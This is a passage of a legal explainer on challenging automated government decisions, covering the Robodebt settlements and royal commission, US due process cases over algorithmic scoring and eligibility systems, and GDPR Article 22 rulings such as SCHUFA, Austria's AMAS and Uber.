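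- It relied solely on the tax office's employment data for that assumption, without evidence that her earnings were likely to have been constant.
- It reached the figure by averaging that data over a longer period.

The declaration does not rule out averaging when payslips or the recipient's own account support it. Some people in the class action had been overpaid, as the department found once it calculated their debts properly, but the original demands were still unlawful because the department had made them without adequate evidence.

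The $112 million settlement was modest, at about $294 each before legal costs if divided equally among the 381,000 people who had repaid something. Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and thought that ministers and senior officials should have seen that many people on benefits do not earn a steady wage. But he found little in the material before him to prove that anyone actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. This made the settlement look reasonable, because without proof of such knowledge people had a much weaker claim to large damages.

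### The documents that changed the case

A new government set up the royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel documents and testimony, in August 2022. Its report of July 2023 gave a very different account of what officials had known. Among the records it examined were:

- **Legal advice from 2014.** A lawyer at Social Services warned that a debt calculated by smoothing annual income might not be consistent with the legislation.
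- **Emails from January 2015.** A Social Services official strongly advised a deputy head of the department against the proposal. She later agreed that the legal advice he described was unequivocal.
- **A briefing to ministers from February 2015.** Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it. It told him that the proposal would need a change in the law.
- **The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015.** It did not mention averaging, and said that the way officials assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change.
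- **Requests for advice from January 2017.** An acting head of Human Services asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful, which the department had never obtained for this scheme. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, told officials to stop work on it because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful.

The commission concluded that at least one senior official had deliberately misled Cabinet. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

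According to Beach, many of the thousands of documents that became public through the commission had not reached the class action's lawyers before they settled. He did not list them, so we can't tell from his judgment which of these records the lawyers lacked. But Murphy said in 2021 that he had seen little evidence of actual knowledge, which suggests that the most damaging ones were missing. Governments can also often withhold legal advice and Cabinet papers from an opponent in court.

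The new evidence supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The claimant must show that an official, while purporting to carry out public duties, acted unlawfully and caused harm. The official must also have known about, or been recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the probable harm. After the government's concession, the official's state of mind was the difficult part to prove. An official who had read the 2014 advice and then helped to remove averaging from the Cabinet proposal could hardly claim to have innocently misunderstood the Act.

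The claim named five senior officials, including the head of Human Services and its chief lawyer. Beach thought the tort was hard to prove, and expected a trial to be largely about what could be inferred about each official's state of mind. He thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known. He saw no serious difficulty in holding the government liable if the applicants proved the tort against the officials. But the case never went to trial, so no court has found that any of the five committed misfeasance. The commission's findings don't substitute for a court's, because at trial the applicants would have had to prove the facts again with admissible evidence.

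### The second settlement

In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked, long after the deadline, for permission to appeal against the approval of the first settlement. They argued that no judge who had seen the new documents would have considered $112 million reasonable. The appeal was due to be heard in August 2025, but the sides reached an agreement after mediation that July. Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. He also set aside the 2021 approval, with the government's consent, so that the misfeasance claim could be added.

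The government will pay up to $548.5 million: $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million to administer the scheme. This is on top of the earlier $112 million and the refunds. People who repaid an averaged debt can generally take a fixed $1,750 without proving loss, unless a recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as the government had recovered. People excluded by that exception, and people who never paid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone eligible for a fixed payment can instead ask for an individual assessment, which could result in much more, including up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, the settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt had materially contributed.

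Only people who registered can receive money from the second settlement, whereas the 2021 settlement did not require registration. About 116,000 people registered, or 34.4% of the class. Beach acknowledged that many class members were likely to struggle with any official procedure, and he accepted some late registrations. Even so, most of the class will receive nothing from the second settlement, and any money left in the compensation fund will go back to the government. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* listed March 2027 as the expected end date for fixed payments and mid-2028 as the start of payments from individual assessments.

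Reopening the case depended on Omni Bridgeway, a litigation funder that paid most of the lawyers' costs and took on the risk of having to pay the government's. Beach accepted that probably no other funder would have done this and that the class might otherwise have received nothing more. The company asked for 15% of the compensation, or $71.25 million. Beach thought that was excessive for an investment of about $5.9 million, much of it made after the mediation had succeeded, and awarded the company $35 million.

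*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that Omni Bridgeway had challenged that decision. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. A higher commission would come out of the compensation fund, but on the evidence Beach heard, even the full 15% would leave enough for every fixed payment and reduce individual awards only modestly, if at all.

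### Whether the tribunal or the agency failed

Most of the tribunal members who dealt with averaging decided correctly, using ordinary legal skills. They also had enough evidence, because the absence of payslips meant that the department had not proved the debt. The 114 decisions that accepted averaging show that legal expertise was uneven, but they don't explain why the scheme lasted until 2019. The method wasn't secret either, and public criticism was intense by January 2017. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point.

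The tribunal's limited reach was a more serious weakness. The commission counted 545 rulings, about one for every 800 people who received an unlawful demand. Even if the tribunal had decided all of them correctly, it would have helped a tiny fraction of the people affected, and it could not order the department to stop averaging.

Outsiders, including the Ombudsman and the class action's lawyers, lacked evidence of what the government knew. The commission found that the two departments deceived the Ombudsman's office when it investigated Robodebt in 2017, and so thwarted one of the best opportunities to end the scheme. An ombudsman can examine a whole system, unlike a tribunal hearing one appeal, but that helps little if the investigation relies on an agency willing to mislead it.

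The commission listed the AAT among the institutions that had failed to hinder the scheme. That is a fair description of the system, but the main failure was the agency's. A department may reasonably disagree with a first-tier ruling, particularly when other members have decided the point differently, and it need not rewrite its policy after every defeat. But it should either appeal or change what it does. Human Services did neither for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. Beach described the underlying problem as moral hazard, in which ministers and departments could take great risks with an automated scheme because other people would suffer the consequences.

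The tribunal made this easy because it held hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. The next person with an averaged debt, or their lawyer, could not cite the previous ruling. Publication would have given journalists, members of Parliament and legal aid lawyers a list of the department's defeats, though it would not have forced the department to stop. The Federal Court might then have considered the question in 2017 instead of 2019.

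### The government's response

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency and Social Services set up systems to identify important tribunal rulings and alert senior officials to them. It also wanted the AAT's successor to publish first-tier social security decisions that involve significant points of law or affect policy. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in October 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now gives agencies guidance on using tribunal decisions to correct their practices.

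The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could have found the fault in Robodebt by comparing the averaging rule with the Act, if its staff had included people who knew benefits law as well as software.

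The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, some of them only in principle. The commission listed 57, and the one the government did not count was the repeal of section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. The paper that left out averaging was a Cabinet document, so a recipient who had requested it in 2017 could have expected a refusal.

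The new law on automated decisions has been slow to arrive. According to BTW Media, the government's March 2026 progress update still listed work on the framework, auditing and data governance as ongoing.

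## Checking whether the person had notice, reasons and a hearing

People who received Robodebt demands could win because the department had no proof that they owed anything. An American claimant can sometimes win without showing that the software got her case wrong, if the government gave her no fair chance to find out whether it did. In a due process claim like this, courts first ask whether she has a protected interest, meaning liberty or property that the Constitution covers. If she does, they ask what notice and what kind of hearing the government owed her.

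A benefit that someone already receives usually counts as property, because the law entitles them to it as long as they meet the conditions. A job that someone can lose only for good cause usually counts too. A bonus may not count as property. In 2016 a federal court in Tennessee held that teachers who missed out on bonuses because of a statistical score had no protected interest in the money.

### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

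The Supreme Court set out the test for the second stage in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when officials reviewed a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctors, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and stopped paying him. He could have a full hearing only after the payments stopped, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before.

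The Court weighed three factors, which judges still use:

- what the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of the extra safeguards

Eldridge lost. Six years earlier, the Court had required officials to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments. But disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so the Court thought people could usually wait longer for them. It also considered medical reports a fairly reliable basis for a decision, and worried about the cost of holding a hearing before every cut. In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture.

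Suppose Nora had already been receiving her benefit when the program ended it. She needs the money for rent, and back pay won't help much if her landlord has evicted her by then. The risk of error is high for anyone paid every four weeks. A letter listing the wages the program counted and the month they came from would sharply reduce that risk, and adding those details to a template costs the agency very little per claimant. A court would probably require those details and, because her benefit depends on need, a hearing before the payments stop.

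Software makes the second factor harder to judge. The Supreme Court measures the risk of error across cases generally, not in rare exceptions. Suppose a program wrongly ends 2% of 100,000 awards, and all 2,000 mistakes fall on the 2,500 claimants who are paid every four weeks. The program looks reliable overall but is wrong about 80% of that group. Human officials rarely make mistakes so consistently. A court should therefore ask for error rates by type of claimant, which an agency may never have calculated.

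### Houston: scores that nobody could check

In 2011 Houston's school district began rating teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved. The software company SAS ran the model, EVAAS, which compared the progress of each teacher's students with the state average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands, the lowest for scores below −2. A teacher whose students' progress was 4 points below the state average would be in the bottom band if the standard error was 1.99 (a score of −2.01), but not if it was 2.01 (a score of −1.99).

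The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective and judged principals partly on whether they met that goal. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014.

In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that most of the Houston teachers had a protected interest in their contracts. Under an earlier appeal ruling, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that the Houston teachers could not show such errors. The district admitted that it never checked the scores it received from SAS, and that teachers who tried to recalculate their own scores would fail. The teachers' expert could not recalculate the scores either, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could.

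Even a known mistake was hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, and that the new analysis might change other teachers' ratings. Smith inferred that a teacher would need the data behind every score to be sure her own was correct.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test after their urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers could question the laboratory's director about its methods, but the appeal court held that due process also required a chance to test the samples. Houston argued that EVAAS was different because a hearing officer could ignore the score. Smith wrote that this argument "beggars belief", given the district's target for removing low scorers.

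The ruling barely addressed the model's quality. Smith asked whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data, and treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question. The teachers lost on the second question. They had to show that using the scores was irrational, and one of their own experts agreed there was good evidence linking the scores to teachers' effect on test results. Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers also believed the method put teachers with many English-language learners at risk of lower scores, but no trial tested this.

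The procedural claim could have gone to trial, but the district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over unverified value-added scores. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

### Arkansas: two different kinds of notice

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. Now a nurse entered the answers to a long questionnaire, and the algorithm put the person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* describes an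 amputee who lost hours because he had no "foot problems". It also claims that the algorithm harmed nearly half of Arkansas's Medicaid recipients, but that must mean nearly half of those in the home care programme, because the algorithm applied only to them.

Legal Aid of Arkansas brought two challenges for people who had lost hours. In the federal one, its clients argued that the department's letters did not explain why their hours had fallen. In 2016 a judge agreed that the letters were probably inadequate and temporarily blocked the cuts for the people who had sued. This due process claim concerned what the state must tell each person, so the department could answer it by writing better letters.

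The state case concerned notice to the public. Arkansas law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The department had consulted on the new assessment without explaining that an algorithm would set the hours. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order stopping the department from using the method, and in May 2018 the trial judge struck it down permanently. The department tried to bring the method back through an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. The department switched to a different assessment the following year.

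The second claim was more powerful because it removed the algorithm for everyone, including people who had never appealed. But a court enforcing a duty to consult doesn't decide whether the rule is good, so an agency can follow the procedure and adopt the same algorithm again. Neither claim required the judges to understand how the algorithm worked, but the litigation exposed faults in it, including a coding error that had reduced hours mostly for people with cerebral palsy.

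### Tennessee: letters that were not true

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it moved to TEDS, an eligibility system built by the consulting firm Deloitte. TEDS applies fixed rules and can decide cases without human involvement. People can qualify through dozens of categories with different conditions, so software that overlooks one can wrongly end someone's coverage.

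Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, was receiving Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal disability benefit that automatically qualified her for TennCare. In 2019 TennCare told her she was not in any group it covered, and sent her a questionnaire that did not ask about SSI. When she appealed, TennCare asked her to identify its mistake, then closed the appeal because she had not supplied the facts it wanted. She reapplied twice, and TennCare refused her both times. After lawyers asked TennCare to check her SSI, it restored her coverage in November. She had spent two months avoiding treatment she couldn't afford.

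DiJuana Davis and her five children lost coverage because TennCare had merged their records with those of another family with the same case number. TennCare sent its letters to the wrong address, so she could not answer them. She learned by telephone that they had lost coverage, and missed an operation that TennCare had already approved.

Both were plaintiffs in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action on behalf of people removed from TennCare since March 2019. After a five-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that programming errors and design defects had caused TEDS to overlook some categories. TennCare had still told everyone it removed that it had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage", which the court found misleading.

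Until December 2022, TennCare's termination letters also cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the rule that applied. More than 179,000 people received one of these letters. Kimberly Hagan, the official with the final say on TEDS's design, admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but testified that other changes had seemed more urgent. TennCare also failed to tell people that they had 90 days after losing coverage to send in missing papers, and it refused hearings to people whose appeals did not raise what it considered a valid factual dispute.

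The court held that these practices violated due process. It also held that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, and that it had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act because the overlooked categories included some for disabled people. The plaintiffs lost several other claims, including one that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people.

Unlike the Houston judge, Judge Waverly Crenshaw made findings about the software itself. "TEDS is flawed, and TennCare knows that it is flawed," he wrote (quoted in the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer*, 2024). He had good evidence, including facts that both sides accepted, records of individual cases and Hagan's testimony. It also helped that TEDS applied fixed rules, because a judge could check a person's records against the category TEDS put her in.

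The plaintiffs won, but relief has been slow. The court ordered mediation, to be followed by a hearing on remedies if mediation failed. In September 2024, an *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the ruling was not final and that the time for appeals had not begun. The Tennessee Justice Center's *Litigation* page, which also reports an August 2025 ruling in another case, describes *A.M.C.* as ongoing. As a remedy, the plaintiffs asked the court to restore coverage to every class member who had lost it. TennCare (2024) objected that this would reinstate hundreds of thousands of people who had given no evidence at trial.

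An appeal might also succeed in part. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Supreme Court made it harder for individuals to sue states under the Medicaid Act. ElderLawAnswers' *Medicaid Act Does Not Provide Private Right of Action* describes a later appeal in which an Oklahoma couple had this difficulty with their claim. The due process findings in Tennessee are safer because they don't depend on the Act. The finding that TEDS missed categories may be more vulnerable, although disability law supports part of it.

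### Florida and other recent rulings

The most important recent ruling came from Florida, where officials rechecked the eligibility of more than four million people on Medicaid after the pandemic. WLRN (2026) reports that 497,918 people lost coverage on income grounds in the year to March 2024 and had not regained it by then. Families sued in 2023, arguing that the state's letters did not give them enough information to challenge the decision.

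According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026), Florida argued that its letters did not need to give individual facts or explain the law, because people are presumed to know the law and could ask a call centre or local office for more information. That argument might be reasonable if the call centre worked, but the judge found that callers could be blocked when lines were busy, wait a long time or receive wrong information (Washington County News, 2026).

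Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled for the families on 6 January 2026, after a six-day trial. She found in a 273-page decision that the letters "border on the incomprehensible", according to *Case Explainer* by Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), who work for the families' lawyers. She ordered Florida to stop removing people on income grounds unless its letters gave the household size and income it had used, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). With those figures, a family whose new baby was missing from the household count, or a worker like Nora whose wages were doubled by mistake, could spot the error.

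The state had maintained that it could not fix the letters, but it did so within months of the order, as Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices*. Judges applying the third *Mathews* factor rely heavily on the agency's account of what a safeguard would cost, and they have good reason to be sceptical of it. The federal appeals court for the region upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, so the order remains in force, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

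Courts acted much faster in an immigration dispute in 2025. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database, got about 6,400 matches, and ended the official student records of thousands of people. Many students learned of this only from their universities, and some of the matches came from charges that prosecutors had dropped. Judges across the country ordered ICE to restore records temporarily, often because it had probably broken its own regulations. They could see that ICE had skipped required steps without examining the matching, which was technically simple. The government began restoring records in late April, within weeks of the first lawsuits.

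### What 44 cases have in common

The legal scholar Giulia Cusenza looked for patterns in American litigation over government use of AI. She drew mainly on two public collections, the AI Litigation Database and the AIAAIC Repository, for state and federal cases filed since 2010, and analysed 44 of them. In The Regulatory Review's *What Do U.S. Courts Say About the Use of AI?*, she concludes that courts decided them almost entirely on procedural grounds, especially due process. She derives six minimum requirements from the violations that courts found:

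- **Notice and explanation.** The person must learn the reasons in enough detail to spot a mistake.
- **A way to contest the decision.** She needs a real appeal, with enough time and help to use it.
- **Access to information.** This includes whatever data and technical details she needs to understand and challenge the decision.
- **Human oversight.** A person must take part in the decision, hear her case or review the result before it takes effect.
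- **Public consultation.** An agency must invite comments first if its system amounts to a legislative rule.
- **Assessment.** The agency must evaluate the system when introducing it and while using it, with periodic independent audits.

The list is a sensible guide for agencies, but 44 cases can't show how often people win. The two collections include only disputes that somebody noticed, so they are likely to miss claims that were settled quietly and people who never learned that software was involved. The pattern also doesn't prove that judges prefer procedural grounds, because lawyers may choose the claim they can prove without the source code. The requirements come from different courts applying different laws, so a given agency may be bound by only some of them. In Arkansas, for example, the duty to consult came from a state statute.

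An agency could send excellent letters, hold prompt hearings and commission audits, and still lose a legal challenge because its program calculates income in a way the statute forbids. Cusenza therefore goes too far in suggesting that meeting the six requirements would shield an agency from judicial review.

### Whether a better letter is enough

The argument for relying on procedure is that judges know how to assess a letter or a hearing, whereas many could not assess a statistical model. American courts can also strike down "arbitrary and capricious" agency decisions, but they need to know the agency's reasons to do so. The Center for Progressive Reform commentary points out that a model's explanation of its output may not match how it produced that output. A judge who asks only whether a teacher could check her score avoids that problem. The Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis shows the limits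 of this approach, because the court thought it enough that he could check the answers fed into COMPAS.

Critics reply that an agency can improve its letters and keep a bad system. The Florida case best supports their argument. Howard's ruling described problems with a decades-old computer system, but the order dealt with what the state must tell people. Better letters will help people who can see that a figure is wrong, but not those who don't open them or who assume the computer must be right. If 5% of the 497,918 people had appealed, the state would have faced nearly 25,000 hearings, and any mistakes affecting the other 95% would have remained.

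Whether an agency can comply by rewriting its letters depends on how demanding the duty is. Florida could meet its duty by printing two facts from the file, but Houston had to let teachers show any error that might exist, and no letter could do that while SAS kept its method secret. According to a statement quoted in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the constitutional standard, so score-based dismissals were over. A duty to tell the truth can also require more than a new letter, because TennCare cannot truthfully write that it considered every kind of coverage until TEDS does so.

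Procedural rights help least when a model calculates its scores correctly but predicts badly. Suppose the agency told Nora that a model had flagged her because her claim resembled past frauds. She would have notice and a reason, but no figure to correct, and a hearing officer could decide only whether she had committed fraud, not whether the model flags too many honest people. If SAS had opened its code to Houston's teachers, the district could probably still have dismissed people for correctly calculated scores that measured their teaching poorly. A claimant who wants to change the system therefore also needs an argument against the software itself, as the plaintiffs in Tennessee had.

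## Deciding whether a human made the decision: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR limits when an organisation may leave a decision to software, which gives claimants an argument against the use of the software itself. It covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an agency can try to avoid it by having an official sign the decision. A court then has to work out what the official contributed, and the file may contain little more than a name and a date.

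### The parts of Article 22

Article 22 applies only if three things are true:

- There is a decision about a person.
- It rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.
- It has a legal effect on the person, as the refusal of a benefit does, or affects her in a similarly significant way, as the automatic refusal of an online loan would.

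A decision may still be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if legislation authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need legislation, because claimants have no contract with it and can't freely refuse consent when they need the money. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

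An official's signature can take a decision outside Article 22, which removes all these protections and the right to an explanation interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. European regulators anticipated this in 2017, when they advised that human involvement must be more than "a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority, information and time to change the software's result. The official who refused Nora could have granted her claim, but saw only a monthly total and had no reason to suspect that it included two pay packets.

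### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman, OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against the company, so OQ sued the authority. A court in Wiesbaden then referred the case to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU).

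In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained a proper explanation, because SCHUFA, which produced the score, would have had no duty to explain its scoring and the bank would not have known how it worked.

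The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. They said that legislation authorising an automated decision must guarantee at least the three rights that people have under the contract and consent exceptions. They left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful, which depended on whether a German statute met the conditions for an exception.

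The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a human's signature. Once the score counts as the decision, the "solely automated" requirement is easy to meet, because a computer always produces the score. The dispute is then about how heavily the human relied on the score, a question of fact for which the CJEU gave no threshold. Refusal in almost all low-score cases clearly shows enough reliance, but a court would have little guidance if 60% were refused.

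### The Austrian job-seeker score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a scoring system called AMAS in 2016. AMAS estimated each job seeker's probability of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period, then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The inputs included age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, career history and the local labour market, but not motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

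A person's group affected what help they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, those with medium prospects qualified for every kind of support. Those with low prospects could use 90–95% of the measures but not the expensive specialised training. An adviser made the final decision on each person's group.

AMAS was due to become compulsory for advisers in January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The authority considered the legal basis inadequate. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but thought that some advisers might simply adopt the score. A lower court overturned the ban that December, reasoning that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention.

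Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, waited for the SCHUFA ruling and gave its own judgment two weeks later. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), it held that the advisers' final say did not take AMAS outside Article 22, since the bank in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had made no findings about what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back.

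The Verwaltungsgerichtshof extended SCHUFA to a public body, the AMS, that both produced the score and made the decision. The CJEU had relied partly on the fact that the scorer and the decision-maker were separate organisations and neither could explain the whole process. The AMS could have explained everything itself, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof relied instead on the danger that an organisation could avoid Article 22 by formally separating the score from the decision. That danger is just as real inside one agency, so the extension seems right.

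The judges also found that the employment service's statute was clear enough to let it process job seekers' data, including health data, for this purpose. But the statute clearly contained no rule allowing automated decisions. An agency may therefore be entitled to use all the data it holds and still need further legislation before it lets a score determine the outcome.

The AMS won the second round. According to PPC Land, the lower court found on 1 September 2025 that advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Advisers always interviewed the job seeker first. They were allowed, and sometimes obliged, to depart from the score, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist colleague to check it. Managers monitored how often advisers changed the results.

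These are good safeguards that other agencies could copy, but they mostly show what advisers were supposed to do. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, so the court probably had little data on how often advisers in the pilot had corrected a score. The court found no indications that advisers would treat the score as decisive, but that is weak evidence when the records no longer exist.

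The deletion also meant that the AMS gained nothing from winning. Its head, Johannes Kopf, put the value of the lost work at about €2.5 million and said the service would not revive AMAS. An order to stop using the data but keep a sealed copy would have protected job seekers just as well and preserved the evidence. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The test is still in use. In June 2026, in a dispute over a credit report, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof again asked whether an automated result had played a decisive role (gesetzefinden.at, 2026).

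If Nora lived in Austria, she would have a good argument about her income. The official refused her because the program's figure was above the limit, so the figure was decisive. The agency would then need legislation that authorised the automated calculation and gave her a real chance to contest it. Her argument about the fraud flag would be weaker if the flag only sent her claim to an official who reviewed it afresh.

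### Uber and Ola: proving that somebody really looked

The clearest rulings on token review involve private companies. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The rulings don't bind government agencies elsewhere, but Article 22 uses the same words for companies and public bodies.

In one case, four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud wanted to know how Uber had reached that conclusion. Uber replied that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team talked to drivers before making a deactivation permanent.

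Turner (2023) explains that the court found Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", reversing the lower court on this point. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers were entitled to the information. Across the three cases, the court also treated other processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating a "fraud probability score".

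Uber lost in Amsterdam mainly because it had to prove that the review was real, and it offered little beyond a general assurance. Missing evidence did little harm to the employment service (AMS) in Vienna, though the AMS had described its training and controls in detail. Even so, requiring the organisation to prove that its review was real is better for claimants, because only the organisation knows what its reviewers do.

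Timing can also show whether a human made the decision. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority considered the case of an energy customer whose application a supplier had confirmed and then rejected within about a minute. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved. A claimant challenging a public body could likewise ask for records showing when the score arrived, when the official opened the file, and when the decision went out.

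Regulators can punish sham review as well as expose it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, the CNIL. The case began in 2020, when the CNIL received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Few individuals could have paid for an investigation of that size. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human review and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

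### Do officials follow the software?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites a 2012 review of 74 papers that found the effect fairly robust across fields. But the best evidence from public administration is more complicated.

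Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, with a total of 2,854 participants. Participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They received a written evaluation of each teacher and a number predicting the teacher's future performance. Half were told that the number came from an algorithm, and the rest were told that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, the stated source did not significantly affect whether people followed the number. In the third, the 1,345 participants were civil servants, and they followed the number less often when told that it came from an algorithm.

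The second experiment also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest number. Participants were significantly more likely to act on the low number when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name than a traditionally Dutch one. The researchers call this selective adherence. The effect did not reappear among the civil servants, possibly because a scandal over childcare benefits had just drawn wide attention in the Netherlands to the dangers of discriminatory algorithms.

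These results don't show that human review works. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, but an official who accepts a number from either without checking it is still not reviewing the decision. Participants also considered an invented case, not a long queue of real ones. Kazim and Tomlinson report that bias is more likely when people must divide their attention between several tasks or when the software's answer is hard to verify, and both conditions are common in a busy benefits office.

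Frequent changes to the software's results also do not prove that officials are improving them. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants. The judges were involved in these decisions, but they made them less fair.

A court should therefore ask for both the share of results that officials change and the share that an independent check finds to be wrong. Suppose officials change 1% of a program's results. That might be reassuring if the check finds errors in about 1% of cases. But if it finds errors in 10%, the officials are missing at least nine out of ten mistakes, even when guidelines tell them to use their own judgment.

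### Changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. The new wording would list when software may decide alone, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. In practice, it would mainly make the contract exception easier for companies to use. Agencies would still need legislation to automate decisions this way. In December 2025 the Austrian authority expected negotiations on the package to last at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde's *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025)). Rijo's overview from October 2026 still describes Article 22 in its original form.

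The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with automated decisions that an official signs. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The right applies even if an official was involved. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

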